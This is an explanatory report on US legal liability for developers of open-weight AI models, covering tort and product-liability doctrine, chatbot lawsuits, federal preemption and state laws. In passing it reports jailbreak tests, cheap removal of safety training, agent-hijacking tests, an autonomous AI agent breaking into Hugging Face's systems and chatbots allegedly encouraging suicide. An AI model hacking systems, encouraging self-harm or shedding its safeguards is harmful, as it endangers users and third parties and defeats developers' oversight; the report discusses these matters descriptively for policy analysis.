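# Liability protection for developers of open-weight AI models: US federal proposals and state frontier-model laws

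## What open-weight models are and why responsibility for them is disputed

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer has published its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model turns inputs into outputs. Anyone can download the weights, change them and run the model on their own machines, and the developer then sees little of what they do with it. This has led to a dispute in the United States over whether the company that trained a model should be held legally responsible when someone uses a downloaded copy to cause harm. Members of Congress have proposed ways to protect such developers, while California, New York and Illinois have placed duties on the largest ones.

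### Weights, access and licences

Training repeatedly adjusts a model's weights to improve its outputs. The resulting weights are saved as a set of files, and anyone with those files, standard software and enough computing power can run the model. Open-weight models range from under 1 billion weights to nearly 3 trillion (Gillin, 2026, *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI*). The smallest fit on a phone, while the largest need hardware that few people outside data centres own.

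The alternative is to keep the weights private and offer access through the developer's servers, as OpenAI and Anthropic do with their leading models. Users send requests through an app or an API (application programming interface, which lets one program send requests to another). Every request goes to a machine the company controls or rents, so the company can record it, refuse it or close the user's account.

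The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* distinguishes "open-weight" from "open-source" AI, though people often use the terms interchangeably. An outsider cannot learn from the weights alone what data a model was trained on or how to rebuild it. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) checked sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the "data recipe" in the Initiative's definition. Some developers do release more, such as Ai2 (2026), an American research institute that publishes its training data as well as its weights. A statute that protected only open-source AI in the strict sense would cover none of the sixteen releases Mozilla checked.

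Licences also vary. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* finds that, among releases with more than 20 billion weights, 81 percent of Chinese models use the Apache 2.0 or MIT licence, compared with 29 percent of American ones. Both licences let people do almost anything with a model and disclaim liability, though a disclaimer is unlikely to bind an injured person who never accepted the licence. Other licences restrict commercial use or require large companies to negotiate separate terms.

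As of late 2026, Chinese companies release most of the popular open-weight models. 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026), a Chinese news summary of an industry survey, names Alibaba (maker of the Qwen models), Moonshot and DeepSeek among the leaders and also lists new releases from Meta, Nvidia, Mistral and other Western firms. UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia expands lineup* adds Amazon's first. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, reports that open-weight models received 60 percent of American traffic in August on OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many different models. That figure excludes everyone who runs a model privately. On a similar service run by the cloud company Vercel, open-weight models handled 36 percent of the text in July but accounted for nearly 9 percent of the spending.

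### From the developer to the end user

An open-weight model can reach users through another company's product, as happened with Cursor, a tool for writing software. Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 and published the weights. Anysphere, the American company behind Cursor, then built its own coding model, Composer 2, on Kimi K2.5, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. Programmers used Composer 2 inside Cursor. In the legal debate, Anysphere and those programmers are all downstream users, a term for anyone who modifies, hosts, builds on or uses a model after its developer has released it.

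Moonshot, as the developer, controlled everything up to publication. A developer picks the training data, writes the licence, and decides how hard to train the model to refuse dangerous requests, whether to test it and whether to publish it.

Model files usually go next to a repository, a website that stores them for others to download. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) describes Hugging Face as the primary global platform for this since 2019. It now holds more than 3 million models. A repository can delete a listing, attach a warning or make people accept terms before they download, but it has little information about how models are used. Friedman's *Reading Hugging Face’s Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets* explains that a "download" on Hugging Face is a request for certain files, which may come from an automated process and doesn't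 directly show whether anyone used the model.

Some modifiers fine-tune a model, which means training it further on new examples so that it does one job better or behaves differently. Others compress it to run on cheaper hardware. 凤凰网 reports more than 170,000 models built on Alibaba's Qwen, and Constellation Research quotes a Hugging Face count of roughly 180 to 210 new ones a day through July 2026. A modifier can strengthen the original safeguards or remove them through further training. The modifier may be hard to find afterwards, since about half of all downloads on Hugging Face are of models made by individuals or by scattered groups with no clear location (Hugging Face, 2026).

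A host runs the model on its servers and sells access. Amazon and Microsoft do this, as do specialists such as Together AI and Fireworks. Hosts have nearly the same control that OpenAI has over its closed models, because requests pass through their machines and they can filter them or ban a customer. But a banned customer can still use the same model through another host, or buy a server and run it themselves.

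The application maker decides which customer records the model can read, which tools it can use, and whether a human must approve its actions. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) describes Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere using Chinese open-weight models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory. DoorDash told congressional investigators that it treats the model's inputs, outputs and proposed actions as untrusted, and that it uses cryptographic hashes to check whether model files have been altered. The end user writes the request and acts on the answer, often without knowing which model produced it.

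One party can have several of these roles. Anysphere, for example, is both modifier and application maker. A criminal with a rented server can be modifier, host, application maker and end user at once, with no one else involved between the release of the weights and the harm. This case makes the liability question hard, because when a commercial host or application maker is involved, there is at least a business that could have noticed a problem and that a court can reach.

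### What the developer gives up at release

A developer that runs a model on its own servers has a record of users' requests and may spot, for example, a user who spends a week asking how to break into a particular bank. The developer gets no such record when the user runs the model at home. NTIA, the telecommunications agency of the US Commerce Department, noted in a 2024 report on open weights that local use limits the ability to monitor misuse. It also noted that hospitals and banks value local use because their data stays with them.

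A developer that releases a model's weights also loses the power to cut off users. In the summer of 2026, export controls briefly stopped overseas access to Anthropic's closed model Fable 5 (Rai, 2026, *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*). No one could have cut off access to weights already downloaded overseas. Users can evade the account controls on closed models. A joint report of November 2026 by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China describes Chinese developers using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to harvest the outputs of American models. But the developer of a closed model can still tighten its controls.

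Users sometimes need a model whose use no company controls. When an autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, the safeguards on leading closed models blocked the company's staff from getting help analysing the attack. According to the Manhattan Institute, they finished the analysis with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model they ran on their own servers.

Flaws are also harder to fix in open-weight models. A company that finds a dangerous flaw in a closed model can correct the model on its servers, and customers get the new version with their next request. An open-weight developer can only publish a corrected version and ask people to switch. Careful users will switch, but someone who wants the flaw will keep the old copy, and someone who dislikes the new copy's safeguards can remove them. The House Homeland Security Committee estimates that removing the safeguards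 from a recent model by the Chinese company Zhipu costs a few thousand dollars of computing. An American developer cited by the committee says the same model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model whose developer had considered it too dangerous for general release five months earlier.

Open-weight models have no real equivalent of a carmaker's recall of a defective part. The committee's chairman and his co-author compare Chinese models with the Huawei equipment that Congress paid to remove from American phone networks. They think the models would be harder to remove, because people can copy, adapt and rename a model and pass it on inside other products, while a radio stays on its tower. A developer or a court can still ask repositories and hosts to take a model down. NTIA suggests that this works better for large or heavily used models, which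 are more likely to run in commercial data centres, where somebody can receive the request. Developers therefore lose almost all control over a model that runs on a laptop, but less over one with trillions of weights, at least as long as few people can afford the hardware.

Developers of open-weight models still control the decisions made before release, and these have measurable effects. In 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek models with common jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to bypass a model's safety training. According to the Manhattan Institute's summary, the most secure DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models tested. Open weights alone do not explain DeepSeek's poor security results, because OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss did at least as well as every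 DeepSeek model in a related test of how easily an attacker could hijack an AI agent. Both tests covered models as their developers released them, so they do not measure how long the safeguards would last against someone willing to retrain the model, which is the situation the liability debate is mostly about.

### Lawsuits, official duties and two levels of law

The law can put pressure on a developer in two ways. One is a lawsuit for damages, in which someone who has suffered a loss must persuade a court that the developer is legally responsible for it. If the claim succeeds, the developer must pay the injured person. The prospect of paying may also make developers more careful, but a suit comes after the harm and needs a victim willing to bring it.

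The other is a regulatory duty. A legislature requires developers to take certain steps in advance, such as publishing a safety plan or reporting serious incidents, and officials enforce the rule, typically with fines that go to the government. A developer that skips a required report can owe a fine even if nobody was harmed, and one that files every report on time may still be sued if its model helps a thief empty someone's account. Injured people can sue under the regulatory statute itself only if it gives them a private right of action, which lets them, and not only officials, go to court over a violation.

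In the United States, these two kinds of pressure also operate at different levels of government. State courts and legislatures make most of the law on compensation for injuries, and California, New York and Illinois have also imposed duties on large AI developers by state law. Congress can override both kinds of state law within its constitutional powers, which lawyers call preemption. Federal statutes often include a savings clause, which lists the state laws or claims they leave in force. A bill described as protecting open-weight developers could therefore block damages suits and leave state reporting rules in force, or do the reverse.

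The phrase "safe harbour" also has more than one meaning. In the liability debate it means protection that a developer gets only by meeting stated conditions, whereas immunity bars a claim even if the developer was at fault. The Manhattan Institute also proposes a "safe harbor for open weights", but it would protect companies from antitrust law, a different legal risk from the one in dispute here. Leading AI companies could cooperate on security if they agreed to release open-weight models on a schedule.

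### Who should pay

In late September and early October 2026, someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. According to public reports cited by the House Homeland Security Committee, the attacker used a Chinese open-source tool for penetration testing (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), and the tool ran on a DeepSeek model.

Suppose the same attack hit an American bank, and the bank wanted to recover its losses. The attacker is the most obviously to blame but probably the hardest to find. The toolmaker made a general model suitable for break-ins, though security staff use such tools for legitimate work every day. DeepSeek trained and published the model but had no way to monitor this use of it. If the attacker rented access from a host, the host might have seen the traffic. The bank itself may have left a gap in its security. A plaintiff's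 lawyer would look for a defendant with money and a presence in the United States. If the model is Chinese, that may well be an American host or application maker.

If the law shields the developer, the loss falls on one of the others or stays with the bank and its customers. A proposal to protect developers is therefore also a decision about who bears that loss. Shielding the developer may still be the right choice, for instance if the threat of lawsuits would stop American companies from publishing weights and leave open-weight models to Chinese companies.

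The government could also address the risk by forbidding release, but in 2024 NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* advised against restricting the wide availability of weights at that time. While release remains lawful, a court has less evidence for judging the developer of an open-weight model, who usually lacks the records that would show what the developer of a closed model saw and whether it reacted. The court can mostly examine only the decision to publish: what the developer knew about the model on that day, what it had tested, and how easily it could have foreseen what someone would do with the files.

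## How existing law would treat a developer whose released model causes harm

If someone sued an open-weight developer over an injury today, the court would apply tort law, the largely judge-made rules on compensation for harm, which cover AI without any new statute. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* describes tort liability as the default unless a law says otherwise. Courts have not settled whether Section 230, the federal law that shields websites from liability for other people's posts, covers AI output.

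*Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) concludes that ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers now. Product liability may also apply, and under it a plaintiff can sometimes win without proving carelessness. A court can also divide responsibility between the developer and downstream users. This is harder with open models, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026).

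### The suits against chatbot companies

The leading ruling is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, issued in May 2025 by Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Sewell Setzer began using Character.AI, an app for talking with chatbot characters, at 14, and killed himself in February 2024. His mother sued Character Technologies, its founders, and Google, where the founders had earlier developed a language model. Conway let most of the claims go ahead. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to a valid claim, so Conway did not find anyone at fault. She also declined, for the time being, to treat the chatbot's output as speech under the First Amendment.

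In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle *Garcia* and four related cases, so no jury heard the evidence. Other courts are free to disagree with Conway. The law professor Eric Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* (2025), thought the heartbreaking facts and the novelty of the technology had confused Conway.

OpenAI faces a larger group of suits. In *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a California court put twelve of them before one judge. The plaintiffs' motion describes eight cases, including five over deaths, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). Coordinating the cases does not decide whether OpenAI was at fault. A federal ruling in April 2026 did not decide fault either. According to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*,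 Judge Richard Seeborg let the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself, sue in federal court while his mother's estate sues in state court.

These suits and the others on Ramakrishnan's list, which names Character.AI, OpenAI and xAI as defendants, all concern chatbots that the companies ran on their own servers. None involves downloaded weights, so lawyers have to reason by analogy about how a court would treat an open-weight developer.

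### Duty, and crimes by strangers

A negligence plaintiff must prove that the defendant owed a duty of reasonable care and breached it, that the breach caused the injury, and that the law compensates that kind of injury. Duty is usually easy to prove when someone has suffered physical harm. According to Lawfare, a company owes this duty to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, and it exists without a contract, though a contract can sometimes limit it.

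A licence disclaimer does little to protect a developer from claims by people who never agreed to it, such as a patient injured by medical software that uses the model. It may well defeat a claim by the business that downloaded the model for that software.

Releasing a model for free doesn't remove the developer's legal duty. *Tainted Source Code* (Choi, 2025) compares donated code with donated food and blood. At common law, the charitable nature of a gift made no difference to liability, though legislatures later added limited safe harbours. *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, also by Choi, traces the assumption that open-source developers are immune to an old, discredited theory of charitable immunity.

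Florida law imposes a duty on someone whose conduct creates a general and foreseeable risk to others, but only if they are in a position to control that risk. Conway thought the allegations in *Garcia* met both requirements. An open-weight developer would argue that it gave up control when it published the weights. But it had full control until then, and giving up control of a dangerous model is arguably the careless act.

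Many of the harms people fear from open weights involve a criminal who deliberately uses the model. Courts hesitate to hold one party responsible for another's crime, but less so when the crime was foreseeable. Under the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American case law, a criminal act does not excuse the defendant if the likelihood of that act is what made the defendant's conduct careless. In 2008 the Florida Supreme Court recognised that a holder of anthrax has a duty to guard against its theft and criminal use. Courts have been far more lenient with ordinary goods, holding, for example, that car dealers need not check whether their customers have valid driving licences.

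A general-purpose model shares features with both the anthrax and the car. Ramakrishnan imagines one that teaches programming so well that a novice learns to break into a crypto wallet, and finds it implausible that the developer should be liable simply for releasing it. The developer might be liable, however, if its own tests had shown the model guiding amateurs through making a pathogen. It could respond that publishing weights is lawful and that NTIA advised against restricting it. This would help its case, but lawful conduct can still be negligent.

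Some people in the industry think the developer of a general model should never be liable for misuse. The AI researcher Andrew Ng has argued that only specific applications should create liability. Ramakrishnan calls the no-liability position indefensible, but concedes that it is unclear how liable developers should be for misuse they could foresee. Judges can rule as a matter of policy that no duty exists, which ends a case before a jury hears it.

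OpenAI is raising the third-party-crime defence in Florida, in suits over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. It argued in one motion that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. It then asked a federal court to dismiss three of the suits, arguing that it is not liable for the criminal use of factual information, as Field (2026) reported in *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. The motions were pending in late October 2026. An open-weight developer could argue more convincingly that it lacked knowledge, since it sees no conversations.

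### Breach

To decide whether a developer breached its duty, a jury compares the developer's conduct with what a reasonable developer would have done. For an open-weight model, the comparison covers little beyond the testing and safety training before release. The developer can also release the model in stages, so that companies running critical systems have time to fix weaknesses in those systems before everyone gets the model.

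Testing a model only in the form in which it is released may not be enough to avoid negligence liability. Because users can train a model to stop refusing harmful requests, a plaintiff could argue that a careful developer would have done the same and tested what the model could then do. But new tools and small amounts of extra training can improve a model considerably after release, sometimes in ways its developer could not have discovered, and developers are not liable in negligence for harm that was unforeseeable.

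The benefits of release also count in deciding whether a developer was negligent. Outside researchers often need the weights to study how a model works inside, and open models may keep a few large companies from controlling the technology. A jury could therefore find that a release was reasonable even though the risk was real. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence to stricter rules largely because it allows this judgement.

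The best evidence of carelessness would probably come from the developer's own files. In *Garcia*, the mother alleged that Google had refused to release an earlier chatbot model on safety grounds and that its employees had warned about users reading too much into a chatbot's words. Conway relied on Google's internal research when she accepted that Google might have known of the danger. Without such documents, a plaintiff would need experts to explain what the developer should have done. Ramakrishnan proposes letting a jury infer carelessness from sufficiently bad model behaviour alone, such as encouraging a child's suicide, but courts have not adopted that rule for AI. The rule would help plaintiffs less if the model had been modified, because the modifier might have caused the behaviour.

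### Causation

A plaintiff must show that the injury would not have happened without the model, and that it would not have happened if the developer had taken reasonable care. If the developer skipped a safety test it should have run, for example, the plaintiff must show that the test would have revealed the problem and led the developer to fix the model or hold it back. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil thinks this requirement will often defeat claims because nobody can trace a harmful output through a model's inner workings. Weil argues for strict liability instead.

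Ramakrishnan answers that judges have often required less proof of causation when carelessness was clear. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court reasoned that if an act is careless because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happens, a jury may find that the carelessness caused it. If courts applied this approach to AI, strong proof that a developer had ignored a specific danger could make up for weak proof of how the danger led to the harm.

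The developer of an open-weight model can argue that the attacker would have used another free model with the same abilities. This argument is strong if a dozen similar models are available, but weak if the model can do something dangerous that no earlier open-weight model could.

Obtaining records is another difficulty. In the suits against OpenAI, the plaintiffs can quote what ChatGPT told the person who died. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) reproduces its last messages to Zane Shamblin, who was 23. With a downloaded model, the only log may be on the attacker's machine, and the plaintiff may first have to prove whose model it was. Courts once let people injured by the drug DES recover from manufacturers according to market share, but models differ from one another far too much for courts to apply that approach easily.

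At least one excuse is unavailable in California, where a 2025 statute bars defendants from pleading that the AI acted autonomously.

### Purely financial loss

A lawsuit over the attack on an American bank imagined in the previous section would face a separate obstacle, because the attack causes no physical injury or property damage. Negligence law protects people against purely financial loss only in narrow circumstances. Ramakrishnan notes that this could complicate recovery when a hacker uses a model to help steal a customer's funds from a bank. The same limits apply to emotional harm without physical injury.

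Product liability claims may fail when the harm is not physical. In December 2025, a federal court in New York dismissed addiction claims against the gambling company DraftKings because, according to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, New York law requires physical injury for product liability claims.

Ramakrishnan wants courts to widen the duty so that developers must take care not to release AI agents whose actions would be fraud or another serious wrong if a person did them. Until courts do so, victims of AI-assisted theft will bear much of the loss themselves, whether or not Congress protects developers. The current limit on the duty does not apply to patients injured when a cyberattack shuts down a hospital, because their harm is physical.

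### Product liability

A company that sells a defective product can be liable for injuries the product causes even if the company was careful. The defect can be a flawed design, inadequate warnings, or a manufacturing error that makes one item worse than the rest. Manufacturing errors will seldom matter for open-weight models, because all intact copies of a model's weights are identical.

In a product liability case, the plaintiff must first persuade the court that a model is a product. Courts have generally refused to treat ideas and words as products, and they disagree about software. In *Garcia*, Conway treated Character.AI as a product for claims about defects in the app, such as the absence of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. A Missouri appeals court treated Lyft's app as a product in 2025. In 2023, a California trial court refused to treat social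 media platforms as products but let negligence claims against them proceed. Lawfare has published an argument for treating AI as a product because of the scale at which it can do harm. OpenAI describes ChatGPT as a "software based service", according to The National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026).

An open-weight developer can't easily use OpenAI's argument, because it provides no continuing service to the user. It hands over a file, which looks more like a product than a hosted chatbot does. A different defence is that product liability covers only those in the business of selling or otherwise distributing products. A free release can still be covered if it promotes another business, as when a company gives away a model to attract customers for its paid services. Ramakrishnan thinks product liability arguably applies to such a release, and almost certainly does not apply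 to one without a commercial motive. On that view, a research institute and a technology company could face different law for releasing identical models.

Courts use two main tests for a defective design. Under the first, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, rely on this test for part of their case against OpenAI. Under the second, courts weigh the design's risks against its benefits, usually by comparing it with a safer alternative, which in practice is close to a negligence test.

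Either test is awkward to apply to model weights. Several of the features at issue in *Garcia*, including the missing age checks and reporting tools, belonged to the app, and with an open-weight model the application maker decides on those. The behaviour the developer trained into the model can still be enough to sue over. The defect that Conway traced to Google's alleged contribution was the human-like character of the language model itself.

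A plaintiff injured by a criminal who used the model would also struggle to name a safer design. Better refusal training would not have stopped someone willing to remove it, and researchers have not yet found safeguards that reliably survive such tampering. The plaintiff might argue that the developer should have kept the model on its own servers, but that is an objection to publishing the model rather than to its design, and a model that works as intended may not be defective.

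On 3 August 2026 the California Supreme Court ruled for the drugmaker Gilead against patients who said it had delayed a safer HIV medicine while selling an older one. The patients did not claim that the older drug was defective. Mondaq's *No Duty To Innovate* reports that the majority expressed "significant doubts" about negligence claims over nondefective products in general. If California courts classify models as products, developers could cite those doubts against plaintiffs who argue that a dangerous but nondefective model should not have been released.

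However, the court assumed without deciding that such a duty could exist, and rejected the patients' version of it. Legal Newsline's *Manufacturers can’t be sued for not rushing ‘better’ products to market* reports that two other members of the court joined a separate opinion by Justice Leondra Kruger, who thought manufacturers could still face some negligence claims that do not depend on a defect.

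A developer can warn of known dangers on the model's download page, where a hospital or software company may read the warnings. The hospital's patients will not read them, and a criminal would ignore them or be attracted by them. In Florida, a failure-to-warn claim fails if the plaintiff did not read the warnings the product had or already knew of the danger. Such a claim therefore suits someone who used the model in good faith and would have acted differently if warned, as Sewell Setzer's mother said she would have.

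### Components and modified models

When another company builds an open-weight model into its own product, as Anysphere did with Kimi K2.5, the model resembles a component. Under the rule Conway applied, a component maker is liable if the component itself was defective and caused the harm. It is also liable if it took a substantial part in integrating the component into the finished product, and the integration made that product defective and caused the harm. She let both theories proceed against Google, which allegedly contributed the underlying model and supplied the computing power that Character.AI depended on.

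One passage of the *Garcia* order comes close to addressing open release. Conway wrote that Google had not supplied a component if the mother meant only that Character Technologies had used technology similar to what Google had made public. Open-weight developers will surely quote this, but it may not help them much, because published weights are a working component, not just research that other companies could use to build one. The rule on integration is more helpful to them. A developer that posts its files and has no further contact with the companies using them takes no part in integration, unlike one that sends engineers to help a large customer.

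The maker of a nondefective component is well protected from liability when the finished product causes harm. In *O'Neil v. Crane Co.* (2012), the California Supreme Court refused to hold a valve manufacturer liable, under strict liability or negligence, for a nondefective part in someone else's dangerous product. The court doubted that manufacturers could insure against the risks of every product that might contain their parts. Ramakrishnan thinks this concern is arguably even stronger for general-purpose models, which have far more uses than a valve.

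A developer is also less likely to be liable if someone else has changed the model. Florida, like many states, follows a Restatement rule that makes a seller strictly liable only if the product reaches the user without substantial change. Compressing a model to fit a smaller computer might not count as substantial, but retraining it for a new purpose probably would. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a university that takes a developer's weights and carelessly retrains them to diagnose rare diseases. If a patient receives a wrong diagnosis, the university may be liable, but a court would be very unlikely to hold the original developer strictly liable unless the developer had reason to distrust the university. Removing safeguards is a closer case because, although it changes the model, every open-weight developer knows that some users will do it.

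A plaintiff might instead accuse the developer of aiding and abetting the person who misused the model. The plaintiff would have to show that the developer actually knew of the wrongdoing and substantially assisted it. In *Garcia*, the claim against Google survived because Google had allegedly tailored its cloud services to Character Technologies' needs. Conway contrasted this with a 2023 Supreme Court case in which Twitter had offered Islamic State the same service as everyone else. A developer that publishes the same files for everyone and never learns who downloads them looks much more like Twitter.

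### Where a claim could succeed

A plaintiff has the best chance of winning when a model causes physical injury in roughly the form its developer released. Ramakrishnan describes a teenager who downloads an open model that encourages self-harm because the developer never properly tested for that behaviour. In this example, nobody has altered the model or criminally misused it to cause the injury. Negligence law covers the case unless a judge makes an exception on policy grounds, and product liability may also cover it if the release was commercial.

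A suit over a mass-casualty attack would be harder to win but could succeed. The plaintiffs would need evidence that the developer knew, or should have known, that its model gave attackers serious help they could not easily get elsewhere. Few cases will meet that standard, but those that do could bring claims larger than the developer can pay, so they may influence decisions to publish out of proportion to their likelihood.

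Lawsuits against the developer are unlikely to succeed if they come from theft victims who lost only money, people injured because another company retrained a model badly, or anyone alleging that the developer aided a criminal it had never heard of. Courts have also generally refused to apply strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities to those who sell or distribute dangerous things rather than use them.

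A federal shield would therefore change the result mainly in cases of death, physical injury and property damage. In weaker cases, it would spare developers the cost of defending themselves. That could matter a good deal to a small developer, since even a claim that ought to fail can be so expensive to fight that the developer settles.

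## What Congress can do: forms of protection and their precedents

The ways Congress could protect developers are easiest to compare using a single case. Suppose a developer's own tests show that its model can guide an amateur through making a pathogen. The developer publishes the weights anyway, and a stranger uses them to kill twenty people. The victims' families sue the developer for negligence in state court.

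### Seven forms of protection

Under full immunity, the judge would dismiss the suit no matter how careless the developer had been. This would happen almost at once, probably before the families had seen the test results.

A conditional safe harbour would end a lawsuit only if the developer had met the statute's conditions. If the only condition were publishing safety test results, a developer could publish alarming results, release the model the next day and keep its protection, unless the statute also required developers to hold back models that fail the tests. Congress would also have to decide whether developers could certify their own compliance or would need someone else's approval.

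An affirmative defence requires the developer to raise the protection and prove that it qualifies. That usually takes evidence, so the families would see some internal documents and the developer would pay its lawyers for longer. Congress can turn a safe harbour into an affirmative defence by placing the burden of proof on the developer.

A presumption of reasonable care gives weaker protection. The court starts by assuming that the developer was careful, and the families can try to prove otherwise. The test results might be enough to do that, unless Congress required "clear and convincing" evidence instead of the usual civil standard, that a claim is more likely true than not.

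A damages cap limits how much plaintiffs can collect without changing who wins. With a cap of $10 million, the twenty families could prove their entire case and collect an average of at most $500,000 each. A cap can also apply to only one kind of damages, such as punitive damages, which courts award to punish the defendant.

The White House's legislative framework of March 2026 is less clear. It urges Congress to stop states from penalising developers for other people's unlawful use of their models. Because penalties are usually fines and not damages, a court might well let the families' suit continue if Congress barred only penalties. Cooper, Weaver and colleagues (2026), in *Takeaways from the White House's Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, nevertheless think the idea could lead to a significant liability shield. Proskauer's *White House AI Framework Stakes Out National Policy Position*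 (2026) describes the recommendation as unclear in its precise limits but short of full immunity, because states would keep their generally applicable laws.

Finally, Congress could exempt developers from regulatory duties. A bill by Senator Ted Cruz would give AI developers two-year waivers from regulations, renewable up to four times, according to Cooper and colleagues. Such an exemption would not bar the families' claim, but it may weaken it, because plaintiffs often cite a broken safety rule as evidence of negligence and can't do so if the rule did not apply.

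### The power to override state law

Congress has only the powers that the Constitution lists. The relevant one is the power to regulate commerce among the states, which covers economic activity with a substantial effect on interstate commerce. Courts ask only whether Congress had a rational basis for believing that the effect exists.

Judges have applied this test to a liability shield, the 2005 federal law that protects gun-makers. In *Gustafson v. Springfield* (2025), the parents of a boy killed by a 14-year-old with a handgun sued the gun's manufacturer and the shop that sold it. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court held that the law barred their suit and that Congress could reasonably see such suits as a burden on a national industry. It stressed that the law covers only companies and products in interstate commerce. A shield for developers whose weights can be downloaded in every state should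 pass easily, but a careful drafter would copy the interstate-commerce limit, since some developers release models for free and without a business purpose.

A lower Pennsylvania court had ruled the other way in the same case, with nine judges writing five separate opinions. Apart from that overturned ruling, appeals courts have always upheld the gun-makers' law, according to *Brief for the United States in Opposition* (Sauer, Shumate and colleagues, 2025). The brief was defending the law, but it cites decisions from two federal appeals courts and the highest courts of several states.

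Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, a federal statute within Congress's powers prevails over conflicting state law, including the judge-made law of negligence. The clause also covers the Constitution itself and treaties, but it does not mention presidential orders. Better Balance's *An Introduction to Federal Preemption* (2017) explains that a federal agency can preempt state law only with authority from Congress, and that an executive order must rest on a statute or on the president's own constitutional powers to be valid.

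President Trump's executive order of December 2025 therefore could not cancel state tort law. It called for a federal review of state AI laws and a task force to challenge them in court. The task force can ask a judge to strike down a state law, but it must show that the law conflicts with a federal statute or the Constitution. No federal statute now bars the twenty families' claim, and the president can't create one by executive order.

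The U.S. Supreme Court set out a further limit on Congress in *Murphy v National Collegiate Athletic Association* (2018). It struck down a 1992 federal ban on states authorising sports gambling because Congress may regulate people and companies but may not give orders to state legislatures. A valid preemption provision must therefore use a power that the Constitution gives Congress and be best read as regulating private actors. The gambling provision failed the second requirement because it gave no one a federal right to run a betting business and placed no federal restriction on anyone who did.

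A federal law worded as an order to the states can still be valid if its effect is to give private parties a right. The Court approved of a 1978 statute providing that "no State" shall enforce laws on airline rates, routes or services, the effect of which is to give airlines a right to set their own fares. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court read the gun-makers' law the same way, as a right to do business subject only to the suits that Congress still allows. An AI statute that gave developers a right to publish weights free of certain claims would very probably be upheld, but one that told state legislatures to stop passing AI bills without giving developers any rights would be vulnerable to constitutional challenge.

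### When a ban on state "requirements" also bars lawsuits

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023), preemption is express when a federal statute provides for it and implied when courts infer it, for example because nobody could obey both state and federal law. In *Mutual Pharmaceutical v. Bartlett* (2013), federal law barred generic drug makers from changing their labels, while state tort law in effect required a stronger warning. The Supreme Court held that federal law preempted the state duty. Open-weight developers can't use this argument today because no federal rule fixes what their models must contain.

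They would need an express provision, and a few words can decide whether it covers lawsuits. In *Cipollone v. Liggett Group* (1992), the family of a smoker who had died of lung cancer sued cigarette companies. A 1965 statute said that no "statement" about smoking and health could be required in cigarette advertising. The Supreme Court held that this stopped legislatures and agencies from demanding extra warnings but did not affect damages claims. In 1969 Congress replaced that provision with a ban on any state "requirement or prohibition" based on smoking and health in advertising. Six of the nine justices thought the new words could cover tort duties, because a company that has to pay damages for a missing warning will add the warning, just as it would under a regulation. The decision blocked claims that later advertisements should have carried stronger warnings, but it allowed claims for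 fraud and for breach of an express promise.

*Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) made this the normal reading. Charles Riegel sued after a balloon catheter burst in his artery during a heart procedure. The federal medical device statute forbids states to impose safety requirements "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. It does not mention lawsuits, but the Court held by eight votes to one that "requirements" includes common-law duties unless Congress indicates otherwise, so Riegel lost.

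He lost partly because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had examined the catheter under a procedure that took an average of 1,200 hours per device, and the manufacturer could not change the approved design without permission. Twelve years earlier, in *Medtronic v. Lohr*, the Court had let a patient sue over a pacemaker that reached the market through a shorter review. That review took an average of 20 hours and checked mainly whether the device resembled an older one. It had imposed no specific federal requirement on the pacemaker's design for state law to contradict. Even a patient whose device went through the long review can sue if the manufacturer broke the federal rules and state law imposes the same duty.

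An AI bill that copied the device statute's wording would therefore protect developers only where specific federal requirements applied to their models. If a bill instead barred all state "requirements" on model safety, a court would probably dismiss the twenty families' suit, though some members of Congress might have thought they were voting only to block state regulation.

Congress can word a statute to preempt state regulations but still allow lawsuits under state law. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), the Supreme Court allowed a suit over a boat engine without a propeller guard because the federal statute preempted only a state "law or regulation" and expressly preserved common-law liability. Congress can leave lawsuits in place even when it reserves safety regulation to the federal government. In *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984), the Court held that federal control of nuclear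 safety did not bar punitive damages under state law against the operator of a plutonium plant.

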